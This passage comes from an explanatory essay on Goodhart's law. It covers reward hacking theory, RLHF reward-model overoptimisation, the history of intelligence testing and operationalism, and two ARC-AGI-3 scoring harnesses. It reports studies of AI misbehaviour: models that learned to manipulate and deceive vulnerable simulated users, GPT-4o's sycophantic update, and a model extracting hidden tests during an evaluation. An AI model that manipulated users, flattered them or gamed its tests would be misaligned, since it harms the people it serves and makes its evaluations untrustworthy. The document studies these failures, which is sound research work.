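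Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make this worry precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a goal "hackable", for a given set of options, if some option in the set scores higher on the proxy than another but is worse for the goal. Otherwise, raising the proxy can never lower the goal. In their example, a robot cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This is safe because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. Rewarding only the attic isn't safe, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

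The safe version stops being safe if the robot can also choose at random. Suppose it can either take a 60% chance of cleaning the attic and do nothing else, or clean the kitchen for certain with a 50% chance of also cleaning the attic. The first option has the higher expected reward, 0.6 against 0.5, but it is worth only 0.6 to the owner, while the second is worth 1.5. The reward and the owner's wishes are the same as before, and the robot just has more options.

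Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. If an optimiser can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal is constant and so ranks all policies equally. But if the set of policies is finite, other safe proxies always exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. The same paper restates the first result in a way that makes it look harder to avoid, because the set only has to contain some policy and every slight variation on it.

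This supports the reply, but the theorem shows only that a bad pair of options exists. An optimiser may never move from the better option to the worse one, and under the definition a trivial loss counts the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for several tasks. Optimising those proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, which is a poor record, but not in the other four.

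The reply also conflates two ways of becoming stronger: searching harder among the same options and finding options of a new kind. If the proxy and the goal agree on the whole set of options, a harder search within it is harmless. In Neth's safe example, an optimiser that uses all its resources can safely raise y by any amount. Even if x could fall to −10, y would rise to 15 and the value to 20.

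New options are a danger, because the manager who could only add machines may learn to alter the moulds. The indicator and the goal can also stop agreeing without any action by the optimiser. If a shortage tripled how much each unit of y counted towards the limit in Neth's example, so that the limit became x + 3y ≤ 5, maximising y would yield a value of about 3.3, while maximising x would yield 5.

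The agreement is only as durable as whatever maintains it. If it depends on a lock on the mould or on favourable prices, it can end when someone opens the lock or the prices change. But a proof that Lean's kernel accepts guarantees that the theorem is true, however many strange proofs a prover can find, even though acceptance doesn't define truth. The reply is therefore right about many useful proxies but doesn't show that only definitions last. The advantage of a definition is that nobody has to check it again when new options appear. When computers began to find chess moves that no human had considered, players didn't need to ask whether checkmate still meant winning.

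An optimiser that has to predict the results of its actions may go wrong even if its measure matches the goal perfectly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers a planner with the right goal but a flawed model of how the world responds, so that the plan that looks better in the model is worse in reality. Restricting the planner to a finite set of policies protects less against a flawed model than against a flawed proxy, because the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect proxy don't guarantee a safe imperfect model. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead such a planner can look if its users will accept small errors.

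### Changing the proxy

Even if no proxy stays safe for ever, people can replace it before it fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how in their model, where the sensitivity of a feature is the value gained from slightly more of it, divided by the resources this uses. On the recommendation site, the sensitivity of a feature at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and quality, both at level 2, are therefore three times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, both at level 6, so they are the right features to put in the proxy. When all four reach level 5, the sensitivities are equal, and any further push for revenue and quality does harm.

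The proposed remedy is to keep checking and always reward the most sensitive features. Each step improves the total value if the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks and doesn't waste resources. A robot that would destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny amount of revenue could do harm before the first check, and it is safest to switch it off immediately. If the designers can also hold the other features constant, they can reach the best attainable state by rewarding the most and least sensitive features together, so that the robot trades one for the other.

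Neth replies that all this assumes information that people with a proxy usually lack. To calculate sensitivities, the designers must measure every feature and know how much each adds to the true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The guarantee of reaching the best state also relies on Compactness, so it does not apply to any value with a lower limit.

He is more sympathetic to the general idea of revising proxies, or of using several at once and requiring good results on all of them. Soviet planners tried both. They added targets for the assortment of goods, for costs and for wages, but each new indicator brought distortions of its own. Pressure to reduce costs, for example, often made it harder to improve products. The more indicators they used, the more likely some were to conflict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives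 conditions for a more modest result, in which a repaired proxy is unhackable for a set of just two policies, the one that maximises it and a trusted reference policy. The proxy then cannot favour the maximising policy over the reference if the maximising policy is actually worse, but this guarantee does not cover other policies.

### Stopping early

Another remedy is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that propose limiting the power of optimisation when an objective may be wrong. Neth's version, which he calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best available proxy while things are getting better, stop when they start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. The people in charge only have to be able to tell whether the true value is going up or down, not measure it.

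On the recommendation site, this would mean stopping near a total of 20 instead of continuing to 14.1. Stopping early doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the value may fall from the first step. It can also come too soon. In Neth's safe example, a wasteful optimiser might lower the value at first and still reach the best possible state if nobody interrupted it.

Telling whether things are getting worse can also be hard. A bad harvest or a rival's sabotage may lower the value while the proxy is doing some good, so people who see the decline have to work out its cause. If the optimiser is an AI system, they must also be able to switch it off. The harm may also appear late. A roof built with weak nails may seem sound until the first severe storm, and by then the factory could have been making such nails for years.

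## Reward models and user approval

People who get bad advice may never find out that it was bad. This is a problem for the developers of AI assistants, who train their models partly on people's reactions to the answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a reward model trained to predict human ratings, because nobody could read and rate every answer an assistant produces in training.

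### From comparisons to scores

RLHF usually takes three steps.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
2. The developers train the reward model to give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b at 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))). If a scores two points more than b, the chance is about 88%.
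3. The developers use the scores to get better answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, many small updates to the language model make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over the trained model's answers, where P is the trained model's probability of giving an answer and Q is the original model's. KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours more answers that the original would rarely have given.

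### Between the score and the user

The score predicts ratings, ratings express approval, and approval indicates that the answer helped the user. All three of these links are evidential.

A reward model can mispredict the ratings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Developers correct such errors when they notice them, so the reward model's score is a proxy by the correction test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls the learned reward "only a surrogate" for what developers want. It notes that optimising the reward can produce repetitive or wordy answers that people judge to be poor.

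Ratings can also be an inaccurate measure of approval. A paid rater in a hurry may pick the longer answer without reading either, and many users of a public chatbot never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Even sincere approval from a user doesn't define whether the assistant helped them. Suppose someone asks whether they can stop taking their heart medicine, and the assistant warmly agrees. They may be grateful and give the answer top marks, so approval fails the description test. Approval comes closer to defining success when someone asks for a joke, because the aim is to amuse them. Some philosophers hold that approval under ideal conditions defines what is good for a person, but a user who approves an answer without knowing the risks is far from those conditions.

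Errors accumulate across the links. If each of the three links has a correlation of 0.9 and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the score and the benefit is 0.9³, or about 0.73. That score is still useful for telling ordinary answers apart, but whether it stays useful under optimisation depends on the kind of errors it contains.

### Ordinary errors

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart treats the score as M = G + error, where G is here an answer's true value. If G and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, answers that score 4 have an average true value of 2. In general, the average true value of answers that score M is

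M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

This kind of error leaves the true value below the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the formula and point out that if this were the only kind of error, the true value could never fall as the score rises.

Anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can remove even the shortfall. If the developers halve every score, the ranking of the answers stays the same, but answers with a revised score of 2 have an average true value of 2. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this idea in a proof, setting each answer's score to its average true value given all the available evidence. Whichever answer an optimiser then chooses on that evidence, the answer's expected true value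 equals its expected score.

Such a proxy is Goodhart-free on average in the strict sense, even though it is only evidence of true value and doesn't define it. It is difficult to build because developers would have to know the distribution of true values and errors in advance, and they know neither for a real reward model.

### A few large errors

Suppose 10,000 answers have true values that follow the same normal distribution. The reward model scores 9,990 of them at their true values but gives the other ten an extra 20 points each. The highest-scoring answer will be one of those ten, since a correctly scored answer would need a true value near 20 to score as high. The optimiser therefore picks the best of only ten answers, which has an expected true value of about 1.5, compared with about 3.9 for the best of all 10,000. A developer who checked 100 answers at random would have a 90% chance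 of finding no scoring errors.

The damage depends on how many answers the optimiser searches through. In the table, each answer is assumed to have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of the 20-point error.

| Answers searched | Average true value of the top scorer | Average true value of the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
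| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

A search of 100 answers rarely includes one with a large error, so the true value of the chosen answer rises. A search of 3,000 usually includes a few, and the optimiser has to choose among them, so the true value falls. With 100,000 answers, about a hundred have the error, and the best of these is quite good. The true value recovers only because every large error is the same size. If some errors were far larger than others, the optimiser would increasingly choose answers for the size of their errors.

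### How fast large errors become rare

Whether this happens depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how fast large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Height has a light tail and wealth has a heavy one, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but many people are a thousand times as rich.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose one reply in a million gets a score that is a million points too high. Such replies add one point to the average score, but users would hardly notice them. If the original model gave them once in 10^18 replies, as it might with a heavy tail, raising the rate to one in a million adds only about 0.00003 units of KL divergence. With standard normal errors, such replies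 would be so improbable under the original model that reaching the same rate would add about 500,000 units.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can therefore get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful. Despite the name "catastrophic Goodhart", the true value returns to its starting average but does not fall below it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty far enough raises the true value without limit.

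They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal, though the evidence from random strings was less clear for the larger model. They then searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string for 1% of replies would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with the same KL divergence as choosing the best of about 1.7 million answers. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings, but found no sign of a heavy tail.

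*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether the score still distinguishes good answers from bad among the top scorers. It first assumes a true value between 0 and 1 and an error independent of it. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the average true value rises with the score until it reaches a plateau, after which a higher score no longer indicates a higher true value. If the error follows a heavy-tailed power law, the average true value rises and then falls back to the average across all answers. If the true value also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the true value has the heavier tail, the score is an excellent guide to it among the top scorers.

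Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal doesn't justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of options, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their numerical results for another distribution, the log-normal, show the true value rising, falling and rising again, as in the table above, but they have not proved this and warn that the calculation may be unreliable.

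*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens as the minimum acceptable score rises towards its limit.

| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal among the top scorers | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
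| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

"Weak" here describes a kind of failure, whereas optimisation that is Goodhart-free in the weak sense only avoids a reversal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead call the law weak when the correlation among top scorers is near zero and strong when it is negative. A power-law error with a bounded goal therefore produces the strong form of the law by their definition but the weak form by the later one, since the goal only returns to its average.

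The example with two normal distributions is benign. The example with 20-point errors counts as "no Goodhart" because, above a high enough score, every remaining answer has the same error and the score ranks them perfectly. The true value still drops from 2.3 to 0.9 along the way, so definitions based on the limit can miss a reversal at the amount of search a developer can run.

### Are the errors independent of the goal?

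Most of the reassuring results assume that the error in an answer's score is independent of the answer's true value. This is hard to believe of a reward model that overrates apologies. Ten paragraphs of apology would have a large error and little true value, because the apologies would both raise the score and take the place of help.

Experimental results also cast some doubt on the assumption. With light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on true values, the true value may dip temporarily, as it does with the 20-point errors, but enough optimisation raises it without limit. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, and their fitted curves never turn back up. Kwa and colleagues, whose own tests point to light tails, attribute this to a dependence between error and true value, though they also mention that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, may have had heavier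 tails than the open ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a temporary dip could look much the same.

Dependence between the true value and the error does no great harm if the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average true value then keeps growing in proportion to the score, provided that true values vary more than errors do. Without that condition, the average true value can fall as the score rises. Suppose the true value and the error both have mean 0, their variances are 1 and 4, and their covariance is −1.5. Answers that score 4 then have an average true value of −1. But nobody would have adopted this score as a proxy, because it would be negatively correlated with the true value among ordinary answers too.

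Other kinds of dependence are more treacherous. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal and the score is perfect for every answer more than one standard deviation from the average. Answers in the middle band get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. If all answers had this error, the average true value would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit. Removing the error from the best answers makes the result of heavy optimisation worse, because nearly all the very high scores then go to middling answers that got lucky. (The paper gives the limit of the average true value as 0. It should be 1, since answers at the top of the middle band need the least luck, but either way more optimisation stops helping.)

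When the worst answers have the largest errors, optimizing the reward model's score can lower the true value of the answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the average true value falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which it falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. A developer who checked only the average and variance of those errors would see no difference between good answers and bad ones.

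### An experiment with an artificial judge

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how the true value changes under optimisation. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare pairs of answers, which produced 100,000 labels, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

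In most cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d).

The constant α gives the initial benefit of optimisation, and β gives the strength of the decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher.

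Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A successful prediction is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards, though this one covers only one family of models.

Best-of-n sampling is hard to push far past its peak, because its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, it would take about 50 billion answers per prompt to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the last one. Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

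Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. Models can now extract hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, so extrapolating from the 2022 curves is risky.

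The gold model's score is constitutive inside the experiment by design. If an incoherent answer gets the highest score, it has the highest true value, whatever readers think of it. Outside the experiment, the gold model is an ordinary reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and it is as much a proxy as the others.

The experiment therefore measures how well one model predicts another, which corresponds to how well a score predicts people's ratings, but not to how well those ratings reflect what people intend. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of error, and give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may have shared mistakes that human judges would have caught.

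### How common the reversal is

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for reversals in small artificial environments such as grids and decision trees. They generated a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to make proxies, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they generated the proxies, and it counts tiny falls along with large ones. Still, the experiment shows that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimised without a reversal.

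Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls in true reward geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction in which the optimiser moves as far as it can, ending at a corner. If the proxy's direction is close enough to the true reward's, both lead to the same corner. Beyond a critical angle, the optimiser at first gains on both rewards but then moves along the surface to a corner where the true reward is lower. They also derive a rule for when to stop optimising that provably avoids the fall.

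Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never fully achieves the objective developers write down, and that this objective never fully captures what they want. Strong optimisation gives good results only if the remaining gap meets narrow conditions, and nobody has shown that it does. They conclude that a strong Goodhart effect is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a firm limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance when it will start to produce bad results.

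Their premises are sound but don't fully support the conclusion. Ignorance of the gap is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst outcome likely. The 19.3% figure doesn't refute them either, since a random reward on a small grid is a poor model of an assistant that talks to millions of people.

The pattern that Gao and colleagues found has persisted in later work on language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Evidence on whether larger language models overoptimise less is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites later work on the direct methods, in which a model of 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less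 than one of 1 billion.

### What reduces it

More human comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that optimisation reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double this square root, a developer has to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, which turns 300,000 into about 8 × 10^21. For the smallest proxy, growth with the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but that growth is also very slow.

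They also prove an upper limit for a simplified model with normally distributed true values. With K as the permitted KL divergence, N as the number of comparisons and p as the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pN)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Developers should therefore let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of their data.

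New comparisons are more useful if developers collect them during training, because they cover the kinds of answers the model has started to give. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d across k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

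*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides the other remedies into more robust reward models and limits on how far training can change the language model. Some developers average several reward models, which works as long as the models make different mistakes. The paper's own method tries to filter out features of an answer that are unrelated to people's preferences, and flags answers that the reward model represents as outliers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model during training, using the language model's internal activity, which changes when the language model is exploiting the score.

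A KL penalty is the most common limit. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, it reduces the problem significantly but also restricts what the model can learn. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it worked no better than stopping training early.

Developers can also cap the score, which rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that this hides real differences if true values have a heavy tail, as trading profits do. A cap also wouldn't help with the 20-point errors. If developers capped scores at 5, the ten faulty answers would tie for first, and picking one of them at random would give an average true value of 0 instead of 1.5.

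### Approval without benefit

These remedies mostly make a reward model better at predicting ratings. They don't help when people approve of something that is bad for them, and a more accurate reward model may then make things worse.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the therapy setting, for example, a model could encourage a user with an addiction to take drugs if that user rewarded such answers.

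In one experiment, only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulated them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

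Williams and colleagues used language models as the users and instructed them to respond in certain ways. The experiment therefore shows what optimisation does if some people reward bad advice, but not how often real people do so. The ratings accurately recorded the simulated users' approval, so the problem was that approval did not reliably indicate benefit.

An assistant can also change what its users approve of. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommendation program has shown them. They gave the developers a measure of satisfaction that underestimated the drift and compared 100,000 versions of the program. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction, but the version that scored highest on it achieved less than 2% of the best attainable satisfaction. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not compelling, evidence about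 real systems.

In April 2025 OpenAI encountered the problem with real users. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

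In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model on the basis of the evaluation and trial results. The users in the trial probably did like the model, so a larger trial of the same kind would have given the same result with more confidence.

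OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and giving testers' doubts more weight in release decisions. A sycophancy test is also a proxy, but it can catch errors that user ratings miss as long as developers don't train their models to pass it.

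## Intelligence tests and goals defined by their measure

The easiest way to close the gap between a score and a goal is to declare that the score is the goal. Becker and Murphy's account of addiction in effect does this, and in the 1920s a psychologist proposed something similar for intelligence.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

During the First World War, the United States Army gave intelligence tests to more than a million recruits. Army psychologists concluded that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring attributed the alarm to a misunderstanding of the tests. He wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test" and that adults go on gaining skill and knowledge long after their scores stop rising.

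Boring started from what psychologists had observed about test scores. People get very different scores, and they can't change them much by trying harder. A second test puts them in roughly the same order as the first. On average, children improve until they are about fourteen, but they mostly keep their rank among children of their age. Boring argued that until psychologists knew more about what explained these facts, they could only define intelligence rigorously as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He admitted that this definition was narrow, and wished psychologists had picked a technical term instead of a word with a much broader everyday meaning.

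Taken literally, Boring's definition makes raising test scores Goodhart-free in the strict sense. By this definition, a child who spends a month memorising last year's questions and is then tested on them has become more intelligent by exactly as much as her score has risen. Boring could ignore such cases because he believed that effort barely changed the scores. But that belief is a factual claim about how scores respond to attempts to raise them, and the definition gives no reason to accept it.

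The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that numerical results make an intelligence test look like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He argued that people know how to isolate length and weight, whether they are measuring soldiers or a heap of bricks. A few years later, a physicist argued that even length is less straightforward than Lippmann suggested.

### Bridgman's operations

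Percy Bridgman of Harvard produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All the existing gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure the pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), this experience and Einstein's theory of relativity made him suspicious of concepts that nobody knew how to measure. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the procedures used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism.

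Bridgman's main example was length. A surveyor can lay a ruler along a field, but an astronomer has to work out the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman concluded that these are strictly two concepts. He thought scientists could call both "length" as a practical convenience if the two methods give the same numbers wherever both can be used, but he saw no guarantee that they would agree beyond that range.

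Boring seems to have coined the name "operationism" for the doctrine in psychology, and his student Stanley Smith Stevens promoted it aggressively. But Bridgman later conceded that his remark about synonymy went too far when taken out of context, and in 1953 he told a symposium that he had created a Frankenstein.

### Too many concepts and no mistakes

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts endlessly. If each procedure defines its own concept, then two intelligence tests measure two different intelligences. If a pupil scored 110 on one and 104 on the other, the difference would not show that either test was inaccurate, because the scores would measure different abilities. Hempel thought this would defeat a central aim of science, which is to explain many observations with a few connected concepts. Scientists also often have to change how they measure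 something as they learn more about it. If temperature were defined as whatever a mercury thermometer registers, nothing could be colder than about −39 °C, where mercury freezes.

Boring didn't follow the strict doctrine himself, because he treated every score as an imperfect indicator of something else. He explained that each test measures a special ability, such as arithmetic, together with a "common factor" that all the tests share. If a score is the common factor plus a special ability, and the two are independent and vary equally, any two single tests have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging ten tests partly cancels out the special abilities, so two such averages based on different tests have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. This fits Boring's observation that combined tests agree with each other better than single tests do. He also said that intelligence can be measured "roughly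 although not very finely", which would be impossible if the score defined intelligence.

The second standard objection is that a test which defines its goal can never be wrong. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that on the most extreme version of operationalism, asking whether a method of measurement is valid makes no sense, because every method is automatically valid. If a printer's error in the answer key marked a correct answer as wrong, choosing the wrong answer would become part of being intelligent.

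Psychologists treat IQ scores as evidence of intelligence rather than as its definition. In 1987 James Flynn reported that young Dutch men had gained about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. IQ scales usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so by the standards of 1952 about a quarter of the later group would have scored above 130, compared with about 2% of the earlier one. If the test defined intelligence, the Netherlands had produced a generation of extraordinary ability. Flynn argued that such a generation should have brought about a cultural renaissance. Nobody had noticed one, so he concluded that the test must measure something only weakly linked to intelligence. Others have explained the gains differently, but they could all discuss his argument, even though its conclusion would contradict itself if intelligence were defined as the test score.

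Neither objection applies to chess, because "checkmate" had no earlier meaning that the rules could contradict. But people called each other intelligent before anyone wrote an intelligence test. Psychologists can redefine the word, but employers and teachers will still want to know about the ability they had in mind before.

### When a stipulation does no harm

Boring himself gave the best reply to these objections. He wrote that "no harm need result" from the definition if people remember that measurable intelligence is only what the tests test, until further research allows psychologists to extend the definition. Anyone may stipulate a meaning for a word, but it is a mistake to use the stipulated meaning to establish a fact about the ordinary one.

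Boring often kept to this. He saw no reason to doubt the value of competent army surgeons who had low scores, and he said that nobody could yet tell whether tested intelligence was inherited. But he concluded that it is largely "predetermined" at about five, because children's relative scores change little after that. Stable scores don't show this, because they could also mean that most children's homes and schools stay much the same and that a large enough change in them would alter the scores. Other psychologists went further. Lippmann (1922), in *The Future For The Tests*, accused Lewis Terman and other leading testers of claiming to measure hereditary endowment when their observations began at the age of four.

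Even a careful user of the stipulated definition soon needs evidence about what the scores predict. A school that puts a pupil in the top class because of her score is predicting that she will learn quickly there. That prediction requires evidence that high scorers learn faster, which the definition cannot provide. If the school never makes such predictions, the definition does no harm, but the school has no reason to give the test.

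Later psychologists adopted a more modest version of operationalism. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that their operational definitions specified, partially and temporarily, which indicators they would rely on. They might operationalise hunger as the time since an animal last ate, for example, while accepting that hunger is something else and that they might find a better indicator. This version keeps the precision that attracted people, but the measure becomes an evidential proxy again, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

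### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

AI benchmarks raise the same problem as intelligence tests. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A person or an AI model has to explore, work out the aim of each game and achieve it in as few actions as possible. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported its results under two test set-ups, called "harnesses". The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

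| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving the model's reasoning made far more difference than increasing its effort. With the second set-up and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It now acknowledges that Astra does not need many more.

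OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and explained in a footnote that the company had used its own harness to better match real-world performance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that people were comparing this figure with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard set-up. With that set-up, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. By November saturation had become less contentious. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, and one at 100%, although it doesn't separate the two set-ups.

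On Bridgman's view, the two procedures used to score Astra define two different quantities, so neither score is a mistaken reading of the other. ARC Prize takes much the same approach and will publish both scores with labels, because they serve different purposes. The standard score compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing a model to use will probably care more about the second, since any developer can switch those features on.

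Within each set-up, the score defines success on the benchmark, but it is only evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. One can easily describe a system that solves all the games but cannot learn to run a shop, so the score fails the description test. As the foundation points out, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life.

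ARC Prize therefore says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, and that it said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### Moving the goalposts

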